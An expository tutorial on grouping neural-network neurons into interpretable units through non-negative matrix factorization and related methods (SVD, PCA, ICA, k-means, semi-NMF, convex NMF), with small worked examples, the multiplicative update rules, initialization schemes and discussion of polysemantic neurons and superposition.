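# Grouping neurons into interpretable units with non-negative matrix factorization and related methods

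## Why neurons are grouped

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Individual neurons, the numbers that the network computes between input and output, are awkward units of explanation because there are a great many of them, several often do nearly the same job, and some respond to several apparently unrelated things. One remedy is to replace the neurons of a layer with a much smaller number of weighted groups and inspect those. Matrix factorization, a family of methods that approximate a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller ones, computes such groups from the network's activity.

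### Neurons, channels and layers

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Each result is the activation of one neuron. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides beforehand what a given neuron will respond to.

The neurons in an image classifier are arranged spatially. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, the classifier behind many of the early findings about neurons. It is a convolutional network, so each layer runs the same set of detectors at every position in the image. A channel is one detector applied at every position, and a neuron is one detector at one position. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture a layer's activations as a cube whose height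 and width represent position and whose depth represents the channels. GoogLeNet's first convolution outputs 64 channels on a 112 × 112 grid, or 802,816 neurons. Deeper layers have coarser grids and more channels. In the version that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) builds for small 96 × 96 images, one block partway through outputs 480 channels on a 6 × 6 grid, or 17,280 neurons.

Language models of the transformer type have no grid. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers for each token. Attention layers move information between tokens. Between them sit MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token's vector separately. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, describe an MLP layer, leaving aside constant terms, as

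$$a = \sigma(Kh), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h) = Va = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of trained weights, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and $a$ is the list of activations, one per neuron. Row $i$ of $K$ determines what neuron $i$ responds to. The neuron adds column $v_i$ of $V$, scaled by its activation $a_i$, to the output. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) counts 86,016 MLP neurons in six layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, or 14,336 per layer.

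### The activation matrix

Factorization works on a two-dimensional table, the activation matrix $A$. For an image, the analyst writes all the channel values at each grid position as one row, so the 6 × 6 × 480 block becomes a table of 36 rows and 480 columns. Each column holds one channel's activations at all 36 positions, and the analyst can reshape it into a 6 × 6 heat map to see where in the image that channel fired. Each further image adds 36 rows.

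The activations of an MLP layer in a language model already form a table, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron, so they don't need to be flattened. A text of 1,000 tokens gives a 1,000 by 14,336 table for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers use the word "neuron" slightly differently for language models and image classifiers. An MLP layer applies the same neurons to every token, so a neuron in a language model corresponds to a whole channel in an image classifier.

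Whether $A$ can contain negative numbers depends on the nonlinear function. GoogLeNet uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU) in all its convolutions. ReLU returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so no entry of $A$ is negative. Many transformers instead use the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), which multiplies the input $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than $x$. GELU nearly matches ReLU for inputs far from zero, but it gives negative outputs for negative inputs closer to zero. For example, an input of −1 gives about −0.16. Gated layers, common in recent language models, multiply the activation by a second weighted sum of the same token's vector. That sum can have either sign, so negative entries can be as large as positive ones. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers, so it suits GoogLeNet's activations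 without modification. For MLP activations, which have mixed signs, Shafran and colleagues use a relaxed variant called semi-NMF.

### The trouble with single neurons

The simplest reason to group neurons is that there are so many of them. Olah and colleagues found that tens of thousands of neurons were far too many to show a user, and that even a few hundred channels could be overwhelming. Software can now draft a description of every neuron, which reduces the labour, but a list of several hundred thousand descriptions still does not explain the network.

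Inspecting neurons one at a time also misses what they do together. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, survey methods that match neurons to concepts by co-occurrence in a body of text, and note that these methods consider each neuron independently. Ablation, which means switching neurons off and observing the output, could find groups in principle, but it would require testing every combination, and 480 channels have $2^{480}$ subsets.

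Neurons also duplicate one another. Olah and colleagues report that GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ears are and in what surrounds them. Someone asking why the network labelled a photograph "Labrador retriever" probably wants "floppy ears" listed once, even if the differences are real. Sajjad and colleagues cite earlier work that classed 85% of the neurons in pre-trained language models as redundant. That work clustered neurons whose activations correlate strongly on a dataset, but such neurons need not have the same effect on the output.

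Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that together promote words starting with a vowel after the article *an*. On 100 prompts where these six were already known to suffice, the researchers switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers and then removed members of the six. They measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-word probabilities are unchanged. The divergence averaged 0.06 with all six in place and between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed. Removing a particular pair raised it to 0.65, removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. An analyst who tested these neurons one by one would have concluded that none of them mattered. Not every group is this redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised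 the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Other neurons, called polysemantic neurons, have no single meaning. Alongside the floppy-ear detectors, Olah and colleagues found GoogLeNet neurons that respond to a mixture of ideas, such as cats and cars. When one of these neurons has a high activation, an analyst cannot tell which of its subjects is present without also looking at other neurons.

Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the cat-and-car neuron had been misread. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he holds that cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour, that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect on it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be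 so opaque after all* reports his estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 307,200 neurons, have one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Much depends on how broad a description can be and still count as one meaning, which a percentage cannot settle.

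Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that roughly a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. They also find that the computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks trained to re-express activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. If these results hold up, polysemanticity is a weaker reason for grouping neurons than it seemed in 2018. The other reasons still apply. For example, a hundred readable neurons that serve one grammatical rule are easier to understand under one label.

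The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the idea in small artificial networks. Each feature has a direction, meaning a pattern of values across the neurons. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, so if there are more features than neurons, some directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two neurons and three features whose directions are 120° apart. If one feature is present, a readout with a ReLU recovers its value exactly, because its overlap with the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. If all three are present equally, they cancel to zero and their values are lost. The scheme therefore works when features are sparse enough that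 they rarely occur together. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. If a layer does hold more features than neurons, a factorization with fewer groups than neurons cannot have a separate group for each feature.

### Groups and coefficients

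Olah and colleagues proposed factorization because channels often rise and fall together, while others hardly fire on a given image. The basic form is

$$A \approx UW, \qquad A_{ij} \approx \sum_{g=1}^{k} U_{ig}\, W_{gj}$$

If $A$ has $n$ rows and $d$ columns, then $U$ is $n \times k$ and $W$ is $k \times d$. The analyst chooses the rank $k$, which is the number of groups, beforehand. Each row of $W$ is a neuron group, with $d$ weights that measure how much each neuron or channel contributes to the group. These weights are often zero or close to it. Each entry of $U$ is a coefficient that measures how strongly one group is present at one position or token.

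Suppose a layer has three channels, for short floppy ears, long floppy ears and fur, and the factorization produces two groups with weights (2, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 3). At a position on a dog's head the coefficients are 2 and 1, so the reconstructed activations are 2 × (2, 1, 1) + 1 × (0, 0, 3) = (4, 2, 5). On the dog's back the coefficients are 0 and 2, which gives (0, 0, 6). An analyst names the groups by looking at where their coefficients are high, and here would probably choose "floppy ear" and "fur". For the table of 36 positions and 480 channels, six groups would replace 17,280 activations with 216 coefficients and 2,880 weights, and the analyst would have six things to name instead of 480. The drawback is the reconstruction error, the part of $A$ that $UW$ does not reproduce.

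The fur channel in this example has weight in both groups. Factorization allows this overlap, which is its main difference from clustering, where each neuron belongs to one group. Shilov and colleagues list this restriction as a limitation of their method, which puts each neuron into only one group at any given setting, because a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Shafran and colleagues compared groups for the seven days of the week and found that all seven shared a core of strongly weighted neurons, while each day also had further neurons of its own. A polysemantic neuron can likewise have weight in both a "cat" group and a "car" group, and the other neurons in each group show which of the two is present.

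### What a group might be

The arithmetic does not determine what a group is. A group may be a compact summary of the layer's activity, a feature that the network represents, or a part that the network computes with. These are different claims, but researchers often conflate them.

A group that serves as a summary only has to reproduce the activations reasonably well and be easy to read. Olah and colleagues present their groups largely as summaries. They compute a new set for each image and do not expect it to apply to other images. If a factorization merges ears and fur into one group, it may be only because dogs in the photographs tend to have both, so the two channels activate together however the network uses them afterwards.

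When we call the group a feature, we claim that its direction corresponds to some property of the input across many inputs. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features, and the lower steps of their scale apply here. Showing that some decoder can read a property from the activations does not establish the stronger claim that we have recovered the direction along which the network encodes it.

The strongest claim is that a group is part of the computation. It implies that later layers use the group as a unit, so replacing the activations with their reconstruction should preserve the output, and strengthening or removing the group should change the output predictably. Shafran and colleagues make a claim of this kind when they describe sets of neurons as building blocks from which the model composes concepts. The merged group of ears and fur could be a good summary and still not meet this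 standard. If the next layer uses ears as evidence for "dog" and fur as evidence for "cat", it uses the two channels separately rather than as a group. $A$ records only what one layer computed, so detecting this requires intervening on the running network.

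## How non-negative matrix factorization forms groups

NMF chooses groups by a single criterion, which is how closely they reproduce the activation matrix. Given a non-negative $A$ and a rank $k$, it looks for the $U$ and $W$ that solve

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \|A - UW\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} \big(A_{ij} - (UW)_{ij}\big)^2$$

$\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), a method for explaining image classifiers, minimizes half of this quantity, which gives the same answer. The formula does not include later layers or the network's output, so the groups summarize only the layer's activity.

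Take four image positions and four channels, which respond to ears, snouts, wheels and windows. The first two positions show an animal, the third shows a car, and the fourth shows both, perhaps a dog leaning out of a car. With $k = 2$, NMF can reproduce the table exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0&0\\ 4&2&0&0\\ 0&0&1&3\\ 2&1&1&3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 2&0\\ 0&1\\ 1&1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&3 \end{pmatrix}$$

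The first group, (2, 1, 0, 0), combines ear and snout, and the second, (0, 0, 1, 3), combines wheel and window. The coefficients show an animal at the first position, a stronger animal signal at the second, a car at the third, and both an animal and a car at the fourth.

### Why forbidding cancellation favours parts

The singular value decomposition (SVD) solves the same problem without the sign constraint. It yields perpendicular directions, and no other factorization of the same rank has a smaller squared error. Principal component analysis (PCA) is an SVD of the table after subtracting each channel's mean. Here we leave the means in, so the sign constraint is the only difference from NMF.

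| | ear | snout | wheel | window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF, first group | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NMF, second group | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| SVD, first direction | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| SVD, second direction | −0.41 | −0.21 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

Both factorizations reproduce the table perfectly, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either, but they describe positions differently. The first position contains no car, yet the SVD writes it as 1.99 times the first direction minus 1.03 times the second. The first term adds 0.87 units of window that are not there, and the second term removes them. The first direction roughly means "something is here" and the second roughly means "more car than animal", but neither tells an analyst what is at a position without the other. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) gives this cancellation as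 the reason why individual PCA components of a network's activations are hard to interpret.

The SVD mixes the animal and car groups because both are present at the fourth position. It requires its directions to be perpendicular to each other, and their coefficients across the four positions must be perpendicular too. The two groups meet the first requirement but not the second. If we delete the fourth position, the SVD returns the two groups, up to scale. With that position included, the first direction has a positive weight on every channel, so any direction perpendicular to it must have at least one negative weight.

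In NMF, no group can remove what another has added. If we gave the animal group a wheel weight of 1 and kept the same coefficients, it would add 1 unit of wheel at the first position and 2 at the second, where the true value is zero, and the car group could not subtract them. A group can therefore include a channel without adding much error only if that channel is active nearly everywhere the group is present. This favours small sets of channels that fire together. The optimality conditions also favour small sets, as Gillis explains in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014). At a solution, every entry of $U$ and $W$ is either zero or at a point where a small change in it would not affect the error to first order. Many entries are zero because the error would fall further only if they became negative.

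This argument depends on the parts sometimes appearing separately in the data. If the animal only appeared in front of the car, every row would be a multiple of (2, 1, 1, 3), and one group would reproduce the table without error. The non-negativity constraint does not split channels that always fire together. The result also depends on the rank. With $k = 1$, NMF gives the same mixed direction as the SVD, with a squared error of 16.3.

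### Faces, and data without parts

Interest in NMF grew after Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung published an article on it in 1999. They factorized 2,429 grey-level photographs of faces, each 19 × 19 pixels, into 49 groups. In the layout used here, each photograph is a row and each of the 361 pixels is a column, so each group is a small image. The groups were local features such as eyes, noses and mouths, often in several versions. PCA on the same photographs gave ghostly whole faces with positive and negative regions. Vector quantization, which represents each photograph by a single prototype, gave ordinary whole faces.

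They also factorized word counts from 30,991 encyclopedia articles into 200 groups. The word "lead" had a high weight in a group with "metal", "copper" and "steel" and in another with "law" and "rules". The other words in each group show which meaning of "lead" applies, just as the other neurons in a group show which meaning of the cat-and-car neuron applies.

Later experiments showed that non-negativity does not guarantee parts. In *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, Hoyer reproduced the 1999 result on the original faces, but on a second collection, the ORL database, NMF produced groups that were whole faces. Earlier researchers had seen the same thing and attributed it mainly to the ORL photographs being less carefully aligned. If noses fall on different pixels in different photographs, no fixed set of pixels corresponds to a nose. Hoyer also ran NMF on small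 patches of natural scenes, filtered and split into lighter-than-surroundings and darker-than-surroundings channels. NMF described them with round blobs instead of the oriented edges that are the standard building blocks for such images.

Poor alignment should matter less for network activations, because a snout contributes to the same channel's column wherever it appears in the image. Parts that always occur together are still a problem.

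Hoyer's remedy was to control sparseness directly. For a vector $x$ with $n$ entries, his measure is

$$\text{sparseness}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_i |x_i| \,\big/ \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The sparseness measure equals 1 when only one entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries have the same size. In the example, the animal group scores 0.66 and the car group 0.74, while the first SVD direction scores 0.23. Hoyer fixed the sparseness of every group at a chosen value and minimized the error under that extra constraint. On the ORL faces, raising the value from 0.5 to 0.75 changed the groups from whole faces to parts. For the natural scenes, he instead fixed the sparseness of the coefficients at 0.85 and obtained oriented edges.

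A sparseness constraint can also keep NMF from finding parts. Plain NMF finds parts in the original faces, but Hoyer got global images from the same faces by setting the sparseness of the groups to 0.2, and again by requiring sparse coefficients and leaving the groups unconstrained. Sparse coefficients allow only a few groups in each photograph, so each group has to cover more of the face. The parts in the 1999 result therefore came from non-negativity together with well-aligned data and a suitable degree of sparseness, and an analyst who sees parts in a network's activations cannot attribute them to non-negativity alone.

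### The multiplicative updates

No formula gives the best $U$ and $W$ directly, so programs start from a guess and improve it. The best-known procedure, from Lee and Seung's *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, alternates between the two matrices, changing one while holding the other fixed.

The derivation begins with gradient descent. For half the squared error, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $U^\top U W - U^\top A$. An ordinary descent step subtracts a small multiple $\eta$ of this gradient:

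$$W_{gj} \leftarrow W_{gj} - \eta_{gj}\big[(U^\top U W)_{gj} - (U^\top A)_{gj}\big]$$

Such a step can push an entry below zero. Lee and Seung give every entry its own step size, $\eta_{gj} = W_{gj} / (U^\top U W)_{gj}$. The first term then cancels the old value and only a product remains. The same reasoning applies to $U$:

$$W_{gj} \leftarrow W_{gj}\,\frac{(U^\top A)_{gj}}{(U^\top U W)_{gj}}, \qquad U_{ig} \leftarrow U_{ig}\,\frac{(A W^\top)_{ig}}{(U W W^\top)_{ig}}$$

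The numerator for $W_{gj}$ adds up channel $j$'s real activations, weighted by how strongly group $g$ is present in each row. The denominator does the same with the reconstructed activations. If the reconstruction is too low where the group is present, the ratio exceeds 1 and the weight grows; if it is too high, the weight shrinks. A perfect reconstruction makes every ratio 1. Since each update multiplies a non-negative number by a non-negative ratio, no entry can become negative.

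Suppose we start the example with every coefficient at 1 and two vague groups, (2, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 2). The squared error is 46. At the first position, the numerators for $U$ are 5 and 3 and both denominators are 13, so the coefficients change from (1, 1) to (0.38, 0.23), which favors the first group, the one with more ear. At the third position they become (0.31, 0.54), which favors the second group. Updating all of $U$ lowers the error to 16.9, and then updating $W$ lowers it to 13.7. After a second round the groups are about (3.09, 1.29, 0.24, 0.50) and (0.90, 0.67, 0.75, 2.75). The wheel and window weights are shrinking in the first group, and the ear and snout weights are shrinking in the second. They approach zero without reaching it, because multiplying a positive number by a positive ratio never gives exactly zero.

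These steps are not small, so one might expect them to overshoot and raise the error. Lee and Seung prove that they never do. Take one column $w$ of $W$, with current value $w'$, and let $F(w)$ be half the squared error for the matching column of $A$. They construct a second function,

$$G(w) = F(w') + (w - w')^\top \nabla F(w') + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w')^\top K (w - w')$$

where $K$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $K_{gg} = (U^\top U w')_g / w'_g$. The function $F$ has the same form with $U^\top U$ in place of $K$. Lee and Seung show that $K$ curves upwards at least as steeply as $U^\top U$ in every direction, so $G$ touches $F$ at $w'$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Moving to the lowest point of $G$ therefore cannot increase $F$. Because $K$ is diagonal, each entry has its own minimum, and that minimum is the multiplicative update.

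The same paper derives similar updates for another error measure, the generalized KL divergence. Gillis notes that this measure is common for word counts. Squared error implicitly assumes Gaussian noise, which is less plausible for tables that are mostly zeros.

The updates are fast because they consist almost entirely of matrix multiplication. Collins and colleagues factorized the activations of more than 6,000 images at once into five groups on a single graphics card, in under a millisecond per image.

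### Local optima and starting values

The error can fall at every step without reaching its lowest possible value. It is a convex function of $W$ when $U$ is fixed, and of $U$ when $W$ is fixed, so in each case any local minimum is also a global minimum. But the error is not convex in both together. Swapping the order of the animal and car groups, along with their coefficients, gives a second perfect factorization. If the error were convex in both, the average of the two factorizations would also have zero error. Instead, the average has two identical groups of (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5) and a squared error of 22.5.

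This difficulty comes from the problem itself, not only from the updates. Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, proved that deciding whether an exact factorization exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Vandaele (2026), in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that finding the best approximation is NP-hard even with two groups. This result does not apply to the four-by-four example because its table has rank two, and every non-negative table of rank at most two has an exact two-group factorization that a program can find efficiently. Tables of real activations are noisy and rarely have such a low rank.

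The multiplicative updates may not reach a local optimum. Lee and Seung wrote that repeated updates were guaranteed to converge to one, but Gillis points out that an entry at zero stays there, because multiplication cannot change it, even if raising it would reduce the error. If we started the example with an ear weight of zero in both groups, the updates could never reproduce the ear channel, and the squared error could not fall below 24. One fix is to keep every entry above a tiny positive number. Another is to reset an entry to a small positive value whenever it is zero and the gradient shows that raising it would reduce the error.

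Because the result depends on where the search begins, analysts often choose the starting values with an SVD. The first pair of singular vectors, one for the coefficients and one for the weights, can always be taken as non-negative when $A$ is, so it can serve directly as the first group. Later pairs contain negative entries. The most widely used scheme, non-negative double singular value decomposition (NNDSVD), splits each vector in these pairs into a positive and a negative part, as Syed, Qazi and Gillis describe in *Improved SVD-based Initialization for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization using Low-Rank Correction* (2018). Multiplying the positive weights by the positive coefficients gives one non-negative table. Multiplying the negative weights by the negative coefficients gives another, because the minus signs cancel, and NNDSVD keeps the larger of the two.

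In the example, the coefficients of the second SVD direction are about (−1.03, −2.06, 2.81, 1.78). The positive parts combine weights (0, 0, 0.28, 0.84) with coefficients (0, 0, 2.81, 1.78) into a table of size 2.95, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The negative parts give a table of size 1.06. NNDSVD keeps the positive parts because their table is larger, so the second group starts as wheel and window in the correct proportion of 1 to 3. The first group starts as the mixed direction, and the updates have to remove wheel and window from it. Plain multiplicative updates cannot change the zeros in the second group. These zeros are in the right places here, but some might not be in a larger table.

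NNDSVD also discards a lot of information, and Syed and colleagues show that its starting error rises as groups are added beyond a certain number. Their alternative keeps both parts of each pair and corrects them with a few updates that require little computation. On a set of face photographs with 60 groups, the error relative to the size of the data was 16.9% with their method and 24.6% with NNDSVD after one round of multiplicative updates. After 100 rounds, the errors were 15.9% and 17.8%. On fingerprint images with 15 groups, a cruder scheme that drops the minus signs had the lowest error after 100 rounds. A better starting point saves time but doesn't guarantee a lower final error, so they recommend trying several starting points and keeping the best result.

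SVD-based starts are also useful with other algorithms. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses NNDSVD to initialize a version of NMF whose objective also penalizes changes in the network's predictions. The extra term rules out the multiplicative updates, so the method takes ordinary gradient steps and projects the result back onto non-negative values.

### Fixing the scale

In the two rounds of updates above, the first group was approaching a multiple of (2, 1, 0, 0) and not those exact numbers. The objective cannot tell the difference. We can double a group's weights and halve its coefficients without changing $UW$, so (4, 2, 0, 0) with coefficients (0.5, 1, 0, 0.5) describes the animal as well as (2, 1, 0, 0) with (1, 2, 0, 1). In general, for any diagonal matrix $S$ with positive entries,

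$$UW = (US)(S^{-1}W)$$

This matters when comparing coefficients between groups. At the fourth position both coefficients are 1, but their equality depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, so it doesn't necessarily mean that animal and car are present in equal amounts.

The usual solution is to give every group a standard size and adjust its coefficients to compensate. If we make each group's weights sum to 1, the groups become (0.67, 0.33, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.25, 0.75), and the coefficients at the fourth position become 3 and 4. This means the animal group accounts for 3 of the 7 units of activation at that position, and the car group for 4. Making each group's squared weights sum to 1 is equally valid and gives coefficients of 2.24 and 3.16. Hoyer standardizes the coefficients instead and adjusts the weights to compensate. Normalization makes the numbers comparable as amounts of activation,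 but not as effects on the network's output.

The order of the groups is also arbitrary, so "group 1" in one run may be "group 2" in the next. Gillis regards the ambiguities in scale and order as harmless in practice. A more serious ambiguity is that, for some data, different groups can reproduce the same table equally well. This comes up later with the choice of $k$.

### Scoring a new input

Once the groups are fixed, an analyst can score new inputs without repeating the factorization. For a new row of activations $a$, Fel and colleagues find the coefficients $u$ by non-negative least squares:

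$$\min_{u \ge 0} \|a - uW\|^2$$

Only $u$ is unknown, so the problem is convex and any local optimum is also global. Each row is a separate problem, so it is easy to score many inputs in parallel.

Suppose a new position has activations (3, 1, 0, 1). The animal and car groups have no channels in common, so we can compute each coefficient separately, by multiplying the activations by the group's weights, adding up, and dividing by the group's sum of squared weights:

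$$u_1 = \frac{3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1}{2^2 + 1^2} = 1.4, \qquad u_2 = \frac{0 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 3}{1^2 + 3^2} = 0.3$$

The reconstruction is (2.8, 1.4, 0.3, 0.9), with a squared error of 0.30. The position looks mostly like an animal and slightly like a car.

The sign constraint has no effect on that result, because both coefficients are already positive. It matters when groups overlap, as the "floppy ear" and "fur" groups did earlier, with weights (2, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 3) on short floppy ears, long floppy ears and fur. Suppose a position has activations (4, 2, 1), which is less fur than the ear group implies. Ordinary least squares fits it perfectly with 2 units of ear and −1/3 of fur. Non-negative least squares doesn't allow the negative coefficient, so it sets fur to zero and lowers ear to 1.83, which leaves a squared error of 0.83. The coefficients are easier to read, but the analyst must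 also inspect the error to see that fur was unusually weak.

The reconstruction error can also reveal what the groups do not cover. Suppose a bicycle activates only the wheel channel, giving (0, 0, 3, 0). Its animal coefficient is 0 and its car coefficient is 0.3, the same as at the animal position above. Yet the reconstruction leaves 90% of the squared activation unexplained, because none of the original four positions had a wheel without a window.

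## What other factorizations do differently

Principal component analysis, k-means clustering and several other methods also factor the activation matrix as $A \approx UW$, but they put different constraints on $U$ and $W$. These constraints determine what kind of group the analyst gets. Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) that the main methods for extracting concepts from image classifiers all fit this form.

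The table of four positions and four channels (ear, snout, wheel, window) is small enough to work through by hand with each method. Its rows are (2, 1, 0, 0), (4, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 1, 3), and NMF factors it exactly into an animal group and a car group.

### Perpendicular and independent groups

PCA first subtracts each channel's mean $\mu$ and then looks for $k$ perpendicular directions of unit length:

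$$A \approx \mathbf{1}\mu + UW, \qquad WW^\top = I$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so every row gets the same means. In the example the means are (2, 1, 0.5, 1.5). The first direction is (0.63, 0.32, −0.22, −0.67), or "more animal and less car than average", and the second is (0.63, 0.32, 0.22, 0.67), or "more of everything". One direction together with the means leaves a squared error of 2.93, while a single NMF group leaves 16.3. But the reconstruction from one direction and the means has negative values at the second position, −0.10 for wheel and −0.31 for window. A ReLU layer never outputs negative values, so passing this reconstruction to the later layers would give them an input unlike any they received in training.

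Subtracting the means can also make PCA miss features that every image shares. Fel and colleagues point out that if every photograph of a dog shows the dog's head, the head adds nothing to the variance, so PCA may not give it a direction. NMF avoids this problem because it reconstructs the activations themselves rather than their deviations from the average.

Perpendicular directions make new inputs easy to score. The analyst multiplies the centred activations by each direction and sums the products to get the best-fitting coefficient. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, use the same calculation to map NMF groups onto new images, but the result is only approximate because NMF groups can overlap. With the earlier "floppy ear" group (2, 1, 1) and "fur" group (0, 0, 3), a position that contains two units of ear and no fur would still score above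 zero on fur.

Independent component analysis (ICA) drops the requirement that groups be perpendicular. It looks for statistically independent coefficients, meaning that knowing how strongly one group is present gives no information about the others. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so the data look more bell-shaped along a direction that mixes several groups than along one that follows a single group. ICA programs therefore search for the directions along which the data look least like a bell curve.

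ICA would recover both the animal and car groups, up to sign and scale, if animals and cars appeared independently across thousands of positions. In the four-row table, however, their coefficients have a correlation of −0.71. Independent coefficients must be uncorrelated, so ICA would have to mix the two groups. Photographs often violate the independence assumption in the same way, since an object at one position usually hides whatever is behind it.

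### One group per input

K-means assigns each row of $A$ to exactly one group, so each row of $U$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each row of $W$ is the average of the rows of $A$ assigned to that group. With two groups, the best solution for the example puts the first two positions together and the last two together. The group averages are (3, 1.5, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5, 1, 3), and the squared error is 5.

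The fourth position contains both an animal and a car but can belong to only one group. It goes into the car group, which then includes some ear and snout activation. As a result, the reconstruction of the third position includes half an animal, although there is no animal at that position. But each group is an average of real activations, so it stays close to something the network produces.

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, showed that NMF becomes a form of k-means if the columns of $U$ must also be perpendicular. Two non-negative columns are perpendicular only if they are never both positive in the same row, so each input, represented by a row of $U$, belongs to only one group. Ordinary NMF doesn't require this, so we can read it as a soft clustering in which an input may belong to several groups in different amounts.

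### When activations have mixed signs

Ding and colleagues used this connection to extend NMF to data with negative entries. K-means already works on such data, because its averages can have either sign while its assignments remain non-negative. Semi-NMF keeps that arrangement but lets the coefficients take any non-negative value. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

$$W = (U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top A, \qquad U_{ig} \leftarrow U_{ig}\sqrt{\frac{[AW^\top]^+_{ig} + [U(WW^\top)^-]_{ig}}{[AW^\top]^-_{ig} + [U(WW^\top)^+]_{ig}}}$$

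The superscript + keeps a matrix's positive entries, − keeps the absolute values of its negative entries, and both set all other entries to zero. The first step is ordinary least squares because $W$ is unrestricted. The second modifies Lee and Seung's multiplicative update so that every term in the ratio is non-negative. Ding and colleagues prove that neither step increases the error. They start from a k-means solution and add 0.2 to every coefficient, because a multiplicative update can't change a coefficient that is zero.

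Allowing negative entries in $W$ brings back some of the cancellation that NMF rules out. Semi-NMF can reproduce the example perfectly with the groups (2, 1, −1, −3) and (0, 0, 1, 3), which we might name "animal, not car" and "car". The first position contains no car, but it gets a coefficient of 1 on both groups because the second group has to cancel the negative wheel and window values in the first group.

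Convex NMF, from the same paper, prevents this by building the groups out of the data. Each group must be a non-negative combination of rows of $A$:

$$W = CA, \quad C \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A \approx UCA$$

Averaging the rows of the example cannot produce a negative wheel weight, so "animal, not car" is no longer possible. The matrix $C$ also lists which inputs make up each group, so an analyst can look at those inputs directly.

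Ding and colleagues compared the methods on a small table of seven data points with five measurements each. Semi-NMF fit the data almost as closely as the SVD, with a residual of 0.27944 against 0.27940, while convex NMF fit less closely, with a residual of 0.30877. The convex NMF groups were closer to the k-means averages, at a distance of 0.08 compared with 0.53 for semi-NMF when all groups were scaled to unit length. Non-negative coefficients alone do not ensure that each data point is described by only a few groups. On seven larger datasets, between 82% and almost 100% of the semi-NMF coefficients were non-zero, compared with 49% to 64% for convex NMF.

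One could also try to avoid the problem by adding a constant to make every entry non-negative. Ding and colleagues tried this on a mixed-sign dataset called Wave. The share of data points that Semi-NMF put into the right class fell from 59% to 50%, about the same as k-means.

### More groups than neurons

The methods so far usually produce fewer groups than there are neurons. PCA cannot produce more groups than neurons, because its directions must be perpendicular and a space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions. NMF has no formal limit, but with as many groups as neurons it can give each neuron its own group and reach zero error, so adding more cannot reduce the error. An analyst can collect a larger set by factorizing each class of images separately. Fel and colleagues note that the groups from all classes together usually outnumber the neurons.

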